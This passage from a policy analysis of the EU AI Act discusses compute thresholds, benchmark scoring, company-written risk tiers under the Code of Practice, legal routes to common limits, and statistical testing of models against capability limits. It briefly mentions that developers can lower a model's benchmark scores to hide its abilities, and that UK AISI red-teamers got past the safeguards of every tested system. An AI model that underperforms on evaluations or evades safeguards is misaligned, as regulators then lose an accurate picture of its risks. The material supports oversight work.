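The Act requires the Commission to amend the 10^25 figure when technical progress makes this necessary. The Commission would do so by delegated act, which changes details of a law without a full legislative procedure. The European Parliament and the member states' governments can block the change.

France asked for the EU's threshold for AI models with systemic risk to be updated in January 2025, as Bertuzzi and Comte (2025) reported in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*. The Commission later planned to brief member states on changing it, according to MLex's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. In April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to an update, and Bertuzzi (2026) wrote that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months. The Commission's online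 edition of the AI Act, based on the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, still gives 10^25 FLOP, and there is no sign of a change since.

That figure has become low, as a simple calculation shows. Training compute is roughly the number of chips multiplied by each chip's peak speed, the share of that speed achieved in practice, and the training time. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40% of peak speed, a cluster of that size would pass 10^25 FLOP in about 18 days, and the 100,000-chip cluster that xAI had installed by July 2024 would do so in three. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million, which many companies can afford.

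They forecast that from 25 to about 2,000 models would exceed the threshold at various dates up to August 2026. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks training compute, had counted more than 30 by May 2026, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026). That figure is second-hand, and it is uncertain because the same website had given 12 a month earlier.

The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code of Practice's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 providers should be covered. The number may already be higher. In October 2026 the Commission was reviewing answers about safety and security from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Commission did not name the companies, and some may not have a model in the systemic-risk class.

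Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, the figure in a 2023 US executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. They wanted the presumption to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because the AI Office has limited staff and the lower threshold would cover older models that probably pose no systemic risk.

### Scoring models on benchmarks

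The Act also allows regulators to identify high-impact capabilities with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) sets out a method developed for the Joint Research Centre. The method comes from outside experts and does not represent Commission policy.

The regulator begins with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The worked example has 33 models and four benchmarks. MMLU-Pro consists of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and GPQA-diamond contains questions so hard that an expert may need more than half an hour to answer one. MATH-level-5 contains difficult math problems, and HumanEval contains short programming tasks.

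The regulator standardises each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its spread. It then applies principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of columns along which the models differ most. This combination, called the first principal component, accounted for 69% of the variation in the example. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, so Hobbhahn and colleagues treat it as a measure of general ability. Written in terms of the original results, as fractions between 0 and 1, it becomes:

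Score = 2.60*M* + 3.27*G* + 2.30*L* + 1.98*H* − 5.25

Here *M* is the result on MMLU-Pro, *G* on GPQA-diamond, *L* on MATH-level-5 and *H* on HumanEval.

GPQA-diamond has the largest weight mainly because results on it were the least spread out. Once standardised, the four tests count almost equally.

The regulator then picks a reference model that it considers borderline and uses that model's score as the cut-off. The example uses GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that scores 0.99. In the table below, models X and Y are invented and the other results come from the study.

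| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Score | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 2.79 | Yes |
| Model X | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 1.93 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 1.83 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.99 | Reference |
| Model Y | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.67 | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.52 | No |

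For model X, the sum is 1.95 + 1.80 + 1.61 + 1.82 − 5.25 = 1.93. For model Y, it is 1.72 + 1.37 + 1.15 + 1.68 − 5.25 = 0.67. A plain average of the four results, similar to a simpler version in the study, gives the same conclusions about both models. GPT-4o averages 0.64, X 0.73 and Y 0.61.

The choice of reference model matters far more than the choice of weights. With GPT-4o as the reference, nine of the 33 models reach the cut-off, including GPT-4o. Hobbhahn and colleagues call that choice arbitrary and say that OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic by July 2025. If the regulator used o1-preview, an early version of o1, only two of the 33 would qualify and model X would drop out. The regulator therefore still has to decide how far down the statistical ranking its rules should apply.

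The study proposes testing models in three steps, with illustrative percentages, because running every test on every model would be wasteful. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro needs no further tests. The rest take GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, where the minimums are 40% and 45% respectively. Only models that pass both steps take the remaining tests and receive an overall score. Model Y would pass the first two steps but fall short at the third. The full proposal also includes parts of two more expensive benchmarks, SWE-Bench-verified and MLE-Bench, which test models on longer programming and machine-learning tasks. The regulator would have to calculate new weights to include them.

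Hobbhahn and colleagues tested the ranking by adding random errors and by removing benchmarks and models, and it changed little. When they removed any one benchmark, the new order had a correlation of at least 0.91 with the old one, where 1 means an identical order. This is decent evidence that the method ranks models consistently, but a model close to the cut-off could still end up on the wrong side. A typical error of 2.5 percentage points on each test shifts the total by about 0.13. Mistral Large was only 0.05 below GPT-4o, so chance could have decided whether it was covered.

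Larger mistakes are also possible. DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest open models of early 2025, came 31st out of 33 because it kept running out of space before giving an answer. A regulator that missed this fault would have exempted a leading model. The study reports the fault and describes the example as a proof of concept.

### Why the benchmarks need regular replacement

The highest possible score, for a model that answers everything correctly, is 2.60 + 3.27 + 2.30 + 1.98 − 5.25 = 4.90. A model that gets 97% on every test scores 4.60, only 0.30 points lower. That gap is little more than twice the effect of the random errors above. Two models that score near the maximum on all four tests could therefore get almost the same result from the formula even if they differ greatly on harder tasks.

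This matters because the cut-off cannot stay at 0.99, a score both models far exceed. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the cut-off has to rise as they improve, and eventually it will reach the top of the scale. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose dropping a benchmark once the three best models come within one percentage point of its ceiling. In May 2025 they thought HumanEval might already have reached that point. They recommend reviewing the benchmarks, the cut-off and the testing instructions every six months.

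Each new set of benchmarks needs a new table and new weights, so scores from different periods are not directly comparable. A rising cut-off also removes older models from the class, although they are as capable as before. That is reasonable for examining new abilities as they appear, but it is a poor way to control a fixed danger, such as help with making a pathogen, which remains when a better model comes out.

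### Safety benchmarks as a second trigger

A model's general capabilities are an imperfect guide to how dangerous it is. A model with mediocre results in mathematics and programming might still help someone plan a cyberattack. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) therefore proposes a "dual-trigger" system that would consider both a model's general capabilities and its results on safety benchmarks, which test directly whether a model behaves harmfully or helps with harmful tasks.

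Safety benchmarks are expensive, so Vanschoren suggests two tiers of testing. Every general-purpose model would take cheap capability tests and a quick check for signs of manipulation or loss of human control. Models that did well on the capability tests, and models intended for sensitive uses such as medicine, would then take detailed tests for dangers like cyberattacks and biological weapons.

This saves money but loses part of the benefit. A fairly weak model that knew a lot about pathogens would score too low on the capability screen and show no sign of manipulation, so it would never be given the biological tests. The second trigger exists mainly to catch such models, so the first tier would need at least a short test for each of the gravest dangers.

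The tests are also immature. Vanschoren cites a survey of 144 safety evaluations, many of them very narrow and some with AI-written questions, which can be unreliable. He considers the cybersecurity tests fairly mature, but those for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. The Commission could already consider such results when it designates a model under Annex XIII, but making them an automatic trigger would be premature.

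### Counting a model's users

The number of users is another possible criterion. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, define a model's reach as the number of people who interact with it directly. They are mainly concerned with bias. A chatbot that slightly favours one political view may have little effect on any single user, but across millions of users it could shift public opinion, even if the model is not especially capable.

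Röttger and colleagues propose that companies offering access to models report each model's monthly user numbers. These would include registered users, unregistered visitors (counted by internet address) and customers who connect their own software to the model, but only those who sent more than a minimum number of requests. The regulator would add up the figures from every company that offers the same model. Röttger and colleagues expect that companies with thousands of users would have to report, perhaps hundreds of companies. They expect the number of users to affect a model's classification only when it reaches millions. They leave open whether the Act allows the Commission to demand these reports.

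User counts would be approximate, because one person may use the same model through several services and one business customer may provide it to thousands of people. Röttger and colleagues reject downloads, press coverage and surveys as substitutes, partly because most people don't know which version of a model they are using.

Reach, meaning the number of users, is a poor criterion for applying the Code of Practice, which concentrates on catastrophic dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control. Röttger and colleagues accept that reach alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A provider with a popular but weak model would have to protect it from theft, which would not reduce political bias. Reach also gives no warning before release, because a model has no public users until then. A model that a company uses only internally would never meet a threshold based on reach.

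Reach is still useful as a supplementary criterion. In the earlier worked example, the risk from a model depended on how many people attempted an attack, and a widely available model gives more would-be attackers the chance to use it. Annex XIII lets the Commission consider reach without imposing the full set of duties on every popular model.

### Computation or capability?

The main advantage of compute is that a developer can estimate it before training, while a benchmark needs a finished model. Compute is also fairly easy to check because there are two ways to calculate it. One uses the chips and training time, and the other multiplies six by the number of parameters active at each step and by the number of tokens (pieces of text or other data) in training. Erben and colleagues found that the two methods usually agree to within a factor of two. They recommend requiring both and investigating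 any large discrepancy.

These checks catch mistakes better than fraud, since both sets of figures come from the provider. Cloud companies could confirm how much computing a customer used, but about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and it is unclear whether the Act gives the Commission access to their records. People also disagree about which computation to count. The Act's recitals include the computation used to generate artificial training data, which is hard to trace. If a developer combines ten models that each used 10^25 FLOP, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest, though they admit that this could let developers hide computation.

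Benchmarks are closer to what the regulator cares about, but a developer can lower its score by training a model to do badly on the chosen tests or by running them in a way that hides its abilities. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect reputation to discourage this, because customers also look at benchmark results. Reputation is a weaker deterrent for unreleased models and for special tests that customers never see. A compute threshold is harder to evade in one respect, because a developer that actually uses less compute will usually get a less capable model.

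The exceptions are growing more important. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that DeepSeek-V3 had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying these two figures together and then by six gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the Act's threshold. Llama 3.1 405B used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the threshold. Yet in the benchmark example, DeepSeek-V3 scored well above GPT-4o and Llama well below it, so the two methods give opposite results for both models. An unnamed speaker quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons said that DeepSeek had shown that frontier capabilities could be reached with less compute, and that the threshold needed to be adjusted and supported by benchmarks.

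Algorithmic progress makes it hard to say whether the threshold should rise or fall. Erben and colleagues report that training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. If that growth continued, a threshold that kept pace with the largest models from late 2023 would have reached 6 × 10^26 FLOP or more by late 2026. Suppose, for illustration, that better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. A threshold that still covered models as capable as those of late 2023 would then have fallen to about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the first figure. The Commission therefore has to decide whether to follow the most advanced models or every model above a certain ability, because no single compute figure can do both.

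Training compute also leaves out the computation a model uses when it runs. Models such as o1 work through a problem at length before answering, and more computation at that stage can produce better answers from the same model. Because this computation usually takes place after training, Erben and colleagues would count it towards the threshold only where it forms part of training. That keeps the rule simple, but two models with equal training compute may then differ greatly in what they can do for a user willing to pay for longer answers. Further training of an existing model, when it takes little compute, creates a similar gap between training compute and capability. Erben and colleagues warn that if such training became the main source of progress, compute thresholds would stop working, although they saw no sign of this in 2025.

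The AI Office could sensibly use compute to anticipate which models are coming, and benchmarks after training to judge whether a model is among the most advanced. Erben and colleagues would rely on the Commission to designate capable models below the compute threshold. This works only if it acts promptly, since the provider of a smaller model may never have notified the Commission. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would free staff to look for such models, but unless models below it were regularly benchmarked, the main effect would be that more of them escaped attention.

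## Company-written limits under the EU Code of Practice, and how they could become common limits

The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, but does not set a maximum level for it. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, fills part of this gap. A company that signs the Code's Safety and Security chapter must write its own risk limits before releasing a model and then stay within them. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, judged the chapter much more rigorous than companies' practice at the time, but pointed out that each provider still decides how much risk is acceptable.

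### What a signatory promises

The chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, requires every signatory to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of whole populations or powerful decision-makers; and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to public health or fundamental rights.

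For each risk, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could occur, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a percentage and a sum in euros, but a label such as "moderate" is also acceptable. A company can therefore follow the Code without stating a risk threshold in numbers.

Under Measure 4.1, a signatory must set its limits by defining measurable "systemic risk tiers" for each of the four specified risks, based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be beyond what the model has already reached. Otherwise, a company could list only abilities its model already had, leaving no limit for the next improvement to cross. The company must also explain and justify how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

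The Code requires tiers to be "appropriate", which its glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. "Best practice" means the methods that providers of models with systemic risk accept as best at the time. An official who wanted to call a tier too lax would therefore have to start largely from what the industry already does, although the Code defines the state of the art as going further.

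A signatory must also leave a safety margin between its test result and the limit. The margin has to allow for the chance that the model improves after the test, that the testers failed to bring out its full ability, or that users get round the safeguards. The Code does not specify how large the margin should be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tier starts at 50% on a test of hacking ability and a model scores 38%. A company that adds a 5-point margin treats the score as 43% and goes ahead. A company that adds 15 points treats it as 53% and has to apply the safeguards for the higher tier. Companies with the same tier could therefore act differently, so a common limit would achieve little unless they also used a common margin.

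Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may develop, sell or use a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or the signatory can foresee that they soon will be, it must keep the model off the market, restrict it or withdraw it as necessary, add safeguards, and then repeat the assessment before going on.

The AI Office learns about all this from two documents. The framework sets out the tiers, the safeguards for each, and the company's forecast of when its models will pass the highest tier reached so far. The company must give the Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. The model report explains in detail why a particular model's risks are acceptable, including the safety margin and the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This report is due by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days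 later if the company has given the Office an interim version and the Office believes it is acting in good faith. The Code does not require the company to wait for the Office's approval before releasing a model. The public gets only summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

A signatory can revise its framework when it considers this appropriate, as long as it records the reasons in a changelog and settles the text at least two weeks before launch. Anthropic's repeated revisions in 2026 show that providers may well do so. CSET is therefore too optimistic when it argues that writing the limits in advance stops providers from adjusting their tolerance just before a release. The Office would at least see each change and could ask about it.

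### How far two companies' limits differ

Limits on cyberattacks show how much freedom providers have. OpenAI's "Critical" level, which Astra reached, requires a model to work with little or no human guidance. Its lower level, "High", covers models that remove bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework instead set its cyber level at the point where a model helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause severe additional expected harm.

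OpenAI's definitions describe the model's abilities, while Google DeepMind's depends on the harm that would follow, which also depends on how many attackers there are and how well their targets defend themselves. For example, a model might let a criminal gang run ten times as many ransomware attacks but need a person to direct each one. It would fall below OpenAI's Critical level because it needs human direction, though it may well reach High. Whether it reaches Google DeepMind's level depends on an estimate of the damage. None of these definitions contains a score, so two careful teams with the same test results could disagree about whether a model had crossed either company's limit.

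METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) gives an example of a more measurable tier. The draft, which METR wrote for an imaginary developer, sets the limit at the point where a model can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Somebody outside the company could repeat that measurement, which is the advantage of such a tier. Before developing such a model, the company would need security good enough to stop most attackers from stealing the weights. Before releasing it, the company would have to check the identity of anyone who wanted to use the model's advanced cyber abilities. METR does not recommend these terms and warns that the safeguards may be insufficient.

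Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, objects that the Office is enforcing definitions that it has little power over and cannot easily compare. The paper proposes a public taxonomy of the choices behind a company's safety claims, such as what it means by "safe" and when it stops testing. Providers could still choose as they liked. The taxonomy would help anyone drafting a common limit, who would first need to know how the existing limits differ, but it would not make a lax tier stricter.

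### Who signed, and what the others must show

CSET reported that Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI had voiced support for the Code by late July 2025. All four signed it, as did Amazon and Microsoft. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, not those on transparency and copyright. Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign any of it, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the law firm UGGC Avocats. A year later, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had explained how its safety work matched the Code.

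A company that refuses to sign the Code still has to obey the Act. Article 55 requires a non-signatory to show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests that such a company compare its own measures with those in the Code, and warns it to expect more requests for information. Meta might therefore have to explain what it uses in place of tiers, but no provision requires it to write tiers. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

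According to a recital in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Such a presumption would mean that regulators assume a company that follows the Code has complied with the law. CSET and UGGC Avocats both wrote that signing the Code does bring this presumption. Providers may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but the Commission can still find a particular tier inadequate.

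### The legal routes to a common limit

The amending law's operative text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), changes only one paragraph of the Act's chapter on general-purpose models, Article 56(6). The Commission still has several ways to move providers towards the same limit. The times below are rough estimates.

| Route | Legal basis | Likely time | Who can block it | How binding it is |
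|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance on "appropriate" tiers | Article 96 | Months | Nobody has a veto | Not binding, but shows how the Commission will enforce the Act |
| Revised Code | Article 56(8) | About a year | Providers, by not signing | Signatories only |
| Harmonised standard | Article 40 | Several years | Standards bodies | Voluntary, with a presumption of conformity |
| Common specifications | Article 41 | Several years | Member states | Providers must follow them or show an equivalent |
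| Common rules | Article 56(9) | A year or more | Member states | All providers |
| Decision against one provider | Article 93 | A year or more, plus appeals | EU courts | That provider only |

This list omits the Commission's power to change the 10^25 FLOP threshold by delegated act, because the threshold determines which models the rules cover and does not limit how dangerous those models may be.

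### Guidance and a revised Code

Article 96 allows the Commission to issue guidelines on putting the Act into practice. It must involve the Board, which represents the member states, but does not need the Board's consent. The Code gives these guidelines some added force, because signatories accept that its safety chapter must be interpreted in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the Act. The Office could announce, for example, that it will regard a company's cyber tiers as appropriate only if one of them starts at or below a stated ability. A company could ignore this guidance at its own risk and argue in court that the Act does not require it.

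The European Commission already publishes guidance on narrower questions. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the Code's rules on who within a company is responsible for managing risk and turns them into priorities and a checklist. A similar document could cover Measure 4.1.

The Office has come closer to a common limit in its treatment of careless rivals. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* describes a July 2026 meeting where the Office and signatories discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, like those in the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. According to *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, a German report, the Office will accept such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and under strict conditions on evidence and procedure. The Code somewhat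 weakens this position by exempting a signatory's model from its security rules if a more capable model is already free to download.

A revised Code could include common tiers. Article 56(8) tasks the Office with encouraging and facilitating revisions. The safety chapter took nine months to draft, and the experts who chaired the work recommended regular reviews, for instance every two years, which would put the first in mid-2027. They also wanted a procedure for emergency updates in very rare cases. But signing is voluntary. Drafters who want every leading provider to sign will be tempted to choose limits that all of them already meet, and a company that dislikes the result can refuse to sign, as Meta did.

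### Standards and implementing acts

A harmonised standard is a technical specification that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one gains a presumption of conformity, and under Article 55 providers may rely on the Code only until such a standard appears. But standards take a long time to write. Those for "high-risk" AI systems, which the Act regulates separately, were so late that the EU postponed the rules for those systems from August 2026 to December 2027 at the earliest. The amending law tells the Commission to request more standards, but only for high-risk systems. Standards bodies, in which companies take part, are also better suited to agreeing on how to run a test than to deciding how much harm a society should tolerate.

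Article 41 lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself, but only after its request to the standards bodies has failed, as when they refuse it or miss the deadline. These specifications would come close to a binding limit, because a provider that departs from them must show that its own solution is at least as good.

Article 56 originally gave the Commission two powers to adopt implementing acts, which are Commission measures that a committee of member-state representatives votes on. One power let the Commission approve a code and give it "general validity within the Union" (SpringLex, 2024). The July 2026 law deleted this power on the ground that codes have too little legal effect to need formal approval.

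*Article 56*, an online edition of the amended text, shows that the other power remains. Article 56(9) allows the Commission to set common rules for how providers meet their duties if the Code is "not adequate". These rules would apply to Meta as well as the signatories, so this power is the most direct route to a single limit.

The power would be awkward to use, because the Commission would have to declare the Code inadequate after endorsing it in August 2025 and after companies had built their procedures around it. A company might also argue that the power has lapsed, since the paragraph that grants it set a deadline of August 2025 for finishing the Code. That argument looks weak, because the Commission has a continuing duty to check whether codes achieve their objectives, and the power would be of little use if it had expired before anyone could see how the Code worked.

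Companies would have a better case on the scope of the power. An implementing act can only specify how to carry out duties already in the law, and a company could argue that it is for the European Parliament and the member states to choose a tolerable level of risk. The Commission could more easily defend a list of capabilities that require safeguards than a maximum number of expected deaths.

The member states could also stop the measure with a qualified majority vote against it in the committee. If the committee gave no opinion, the Commission would probably have to go to an appeal committee, as EU procedure requires for measures that protect human health or safety. The Parliament has no veto over implementing acts.

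### A decision against one provider

The Commission can also challenge a single company's tier without writing a common rule. Its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, and Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. If the Commission found that a provider had set its cyber tier so high that a dangerous model went on sale without adequate safeguards, it could require more safeguards under Article 93, and could resort to fines or withdrawal from the market if needed. Its decision would bind only that provider, but others with a similar tier would have good reason to lower theirs.

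The provider would probably go to court. A judgment on what Article 55 requires would carry weight for every provider, so it would be more valuable than guidance, but it could take years and might depend on a narrow feature of the case. The Office would be in a stronger position if it published guidance first and then acted against a company that had disregarded it, since that company could hardly claim it didn't know what the Office expected.

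### Flexible principles or fixed rules

Any of these routes could produce a precise limit or a vague one. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares broad principles with specific rules. A principle might require advanced AI systems to be safe and secure, while a rule might require a company to test for dangerous capabilities under a particular protocol. Rules give companies more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles cost more to enforce, but they adapt better to new circumstances and suit a regulator that does not yet know which behaviour to require.

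They recommended that governments start mainly with principles, closely supervise how companies apply them, urgently build up regulators' expertise, and probably move towards rules over time. This advice assumes that AI's risks are poorly understood and changing fast, and that many safety practices are immature. It also assumes that developers are best placed to improve those practices but do not have the public's interests at heart, and that they can cope with some uncertainty about what the law requires. Finally, it assumes that regulators know too little to write detailed rules but enough to judge whether a company's practice is adequate. If these assumptions are wrong, the case for rules is stronger.

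The Code closely resembles their starting point. Some of the assumptions have become less convincing since 2024. Companies have now spent several years writing capability limits, so a regulator would not have to invent one from nothing. Anthropic and OpenAI have also asked for common rules. The doubt about regulators' expertise remains serious. The Code's chairs wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, but the amending law provides only for "adequate resources".

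Fixed limits can go out of date quickly, but this is more of a problem for the 10^25 FLOP threshold than for a limit on capability, because a dangerous ability stays dangerous when better models appear, unless society improves its defences. Many new models crossing a capability limit does not show that the limit is obsolete. The tests for a capability do go out of date, as benchmarks do, so a regulator could fix the capability in a lasting rule and update the test through guidance every few months.

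Limits that companies write for themselves have a different weakness, because in practice the most lenient company sets the limit for everyone. Suppose three providers start their cyber tiers at 30%, 50% and 70% on the same test, and each has a model that scores 65%. The first two must add safeguards to their models, and the third need not. Attackers will use the third model, so the stricter companies take on the burden of safeguards without making the public much safer.

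A common minimum would deal with this and still leave room for principles elsewhere. This fits the view of Schuett and colleagues that some requirements need more detail than others. For each of the four specified risks, the Office could name a capability that always requires safeguards and set a minimum safety margin. Providers could still set stricter tiers and choose how to protect their models. The Office could issue this as guidance within months and propose it for the Code in 2027, while the Commission kept Article 56(9) for use if major providers refused. The greatest danger would be setting the minimum too low, because companies with stricter limits could then cite it to justify relaxing them. The guidance would need to make clear that a company can meet the minimum and still be taking an unacceptable risk.

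## Testing whether a model has crossed the limit

Suppose a regulator requires extra safeguards for any model that can solve half of a given class of hacking challenges. Someone then has to test whether a particular model can. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) described how it tests models in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written after about a year of testing. It thought the science was too immature for outside tests to certify a model as safe. A legally binding decision would rely much more heavily on a test result than the institute's voluntary work has.

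### One test from start to finish

Testing begins with a request for access to the model, preferably before release. Companies have so far granted this access by agreement. UK AISI asks for more access than ordinary customers get. In its cyber tests, it switches off the developers' classifiers, the filters that block dangerous use, to measure the most a model can do. It may also read a model's full chain of thought, the text in which the model works through a problem before acting.

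Testing the unfiltered model shows whether it has crossed a capability threshold, but a regulator would also need the ordinary, filtered version to check whether the safeguards hold. UK AISI tests safeguards by trying to break them. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time the institute's staff needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, although they could still get past the protections on every system.

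Staff then choose tasks that match the steps in a risk model. If the feared attacker is a novice, the prompts should reflect a novice's limited knowledge. The set of tasks has to be broad, because UK AISI found that a model's results can vary greatly between branches of hacking. Where the real task would be dangerous, staff use a harmless substitute and work with specialists to check that it is fair.

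Many of the cyber tasks are "capture the flag" challenges, in which an agent (a model that has tools and works through many steps by itself) must find a piece of text hidden in a target computer system. Software can score the result, since the agent either finds the text or doesn't. UK AISI eventually wants to define in advance which results would put a model over each threshold. A regulator would have to do so from the start, or companies could accuse it of moving the limit after seeing the results.

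There is little time to test a model before its release, so UK AISI proposed testing in three tiers, where a worrying or surprising result in one tier leads to the next.

| Tier | Methods | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated questions and tasks in many areas | A few days, or one to two weeks with checks and reporting |
| Standard | Elicitation by hand, new attacks on safeguards, some probing by specialists | One to two weeks |
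| Elevated | Full probing by specialists, sometimes trials with human participants | Several weeks |

It did not know how often the light tier would miss a danger that a slower test would find.

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability. Staff rewrite prompts, adjust settings, train the model further on similar tasks, and build software that lets it browse the internet, manage files or try again. They do this tuning on different tasks from the ones they score, since otherwise the score would be too high.

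A score also needs a human comparison. Solving half the tasks is more worrying if few professionals could do the same than if a student could. The comparison depends on choices that are easy to overlook, such as how long people get, whether they may search the internet and whether they have a reason to try hard. For biological misuse, it is often more useful to compare novices who have the model with novices who have only a search engine, but such trials are too slow to run for every danger.

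Finally, the institute gives companies feedback and informs the government of its findings. As Ilott and Leung explain, it cannot publish everything because the results often contain sensitive material. If a result led to a ban, at least the company would need to see enough of the evidence to contest it.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of more than 30 systems. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, it found that systems had knowledge of biology and chemistry well beyond PhD level, and that agents with search or programming tools were increasingly useful for parts of biological design. These findings are stronger evidence about knowledge and design work than about whether a novice could carry out the laboratory steps, which is what a threshold like Righetti's depends on.

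### Eighteen passes out of forty

A model that solves 18 of 40 hacking tasks scores 45%, which is below the 50% limit. But those tasks are only a sample of all the tasks the regulator cares about, and the model might have scored differently on another 40.

Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions, gives a range for the model's true success rate:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

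Here *p* = 0.45 is the score, *n* = 40 is the number of tasks, and *z* = 1.96 gives a 95% interval. The interval runs from about 31% to 60%. The limit lies well inside that range, so the test cannot show whether the model has crossed it.

Using more tasks would narrow the interval. If the score stayed at 45%, the regulator would need nearly 400 tasks before the top of the interval fell below 50%. Running the same 40 tasks ten times would not be a substitute, because it mostly measures how reliably the model solves those 40 and doesn't show whether they are typical.

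A safety margin like the one in the Code of Practice settles the case by deciding in advance whom an uncertain result counts against. Adding 15 points to the model's score puts it over the limit. Under this rule, any model that passes at least 14 of the 40 tasks counts as over. The table gives the chance that this happens for models of different true ability, assuming the tasks are independent.

| True success rate | Over the limit with no margin (20 or more passes) | Over the limit with a 15-point margin (14 or more passes) |
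|---|---|---|
| 30% | Under 1% | 30% |
| 40% | 13% | 79% |
| 50% | 56% | 98% |
| 60% | 93% | Over 99% |

Without a margin, the test misses a model exactly at the limit 44% of the time. The margin cuts that to 2%, but it causes more false alarms. If a model's true rate is 40%, safely under the limit, its developer would still have to add safeguards or delay release about four times out of five.

A larger test produces fewer false alarms. With 160 tasks, a margin of 7.5 points protects the public almost as well as the small test's wider margin, and the false alarm rate for the 40% model falls from 79% to under 30%. Good tasks take a lot of specialist work to write, but a regulator that wants strict limits without stopping harmless models has to pay for them. It could also screen models with the small test and its wide margin, then give the larger test to any that fail before making a decision.

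### Why a measured score can be wrong

The margin in this example covers only sampling error. It assumes that the testers saw the model's full ability, but UK AISI wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get close to what a determined attacker could achieve. If elicitation is weak, adding tasks would only make the regulator more certain of a figure that is too low.

A model's abilities can also grow after the test. UK AISI lists several causes, including new tools such as web search, a service that lets customers train the model further, and agent software written by outsiders. It suggests testing again after such changes. A legal limit would therefore have to apply to a model together with its tools, and clearance would have to lapse when either changed substantially.

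Some failures appear only during extended use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed in new ways during limited internal use. The existing pre-release tests had not caught these failures, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests from them.

Saturated tests are little use for ranking the best models, but they can still show that a model has crossed a fixed limit. If models score 95% on a test, they are over a limit of 50%, though the test cannot be used to set a higher limit that triggers stricter safeguards. Vanschoren adds that any fixed benchmark may miss unforeseen kinds of harm, and recommends that human experts probe models and that monitoring continue after release.

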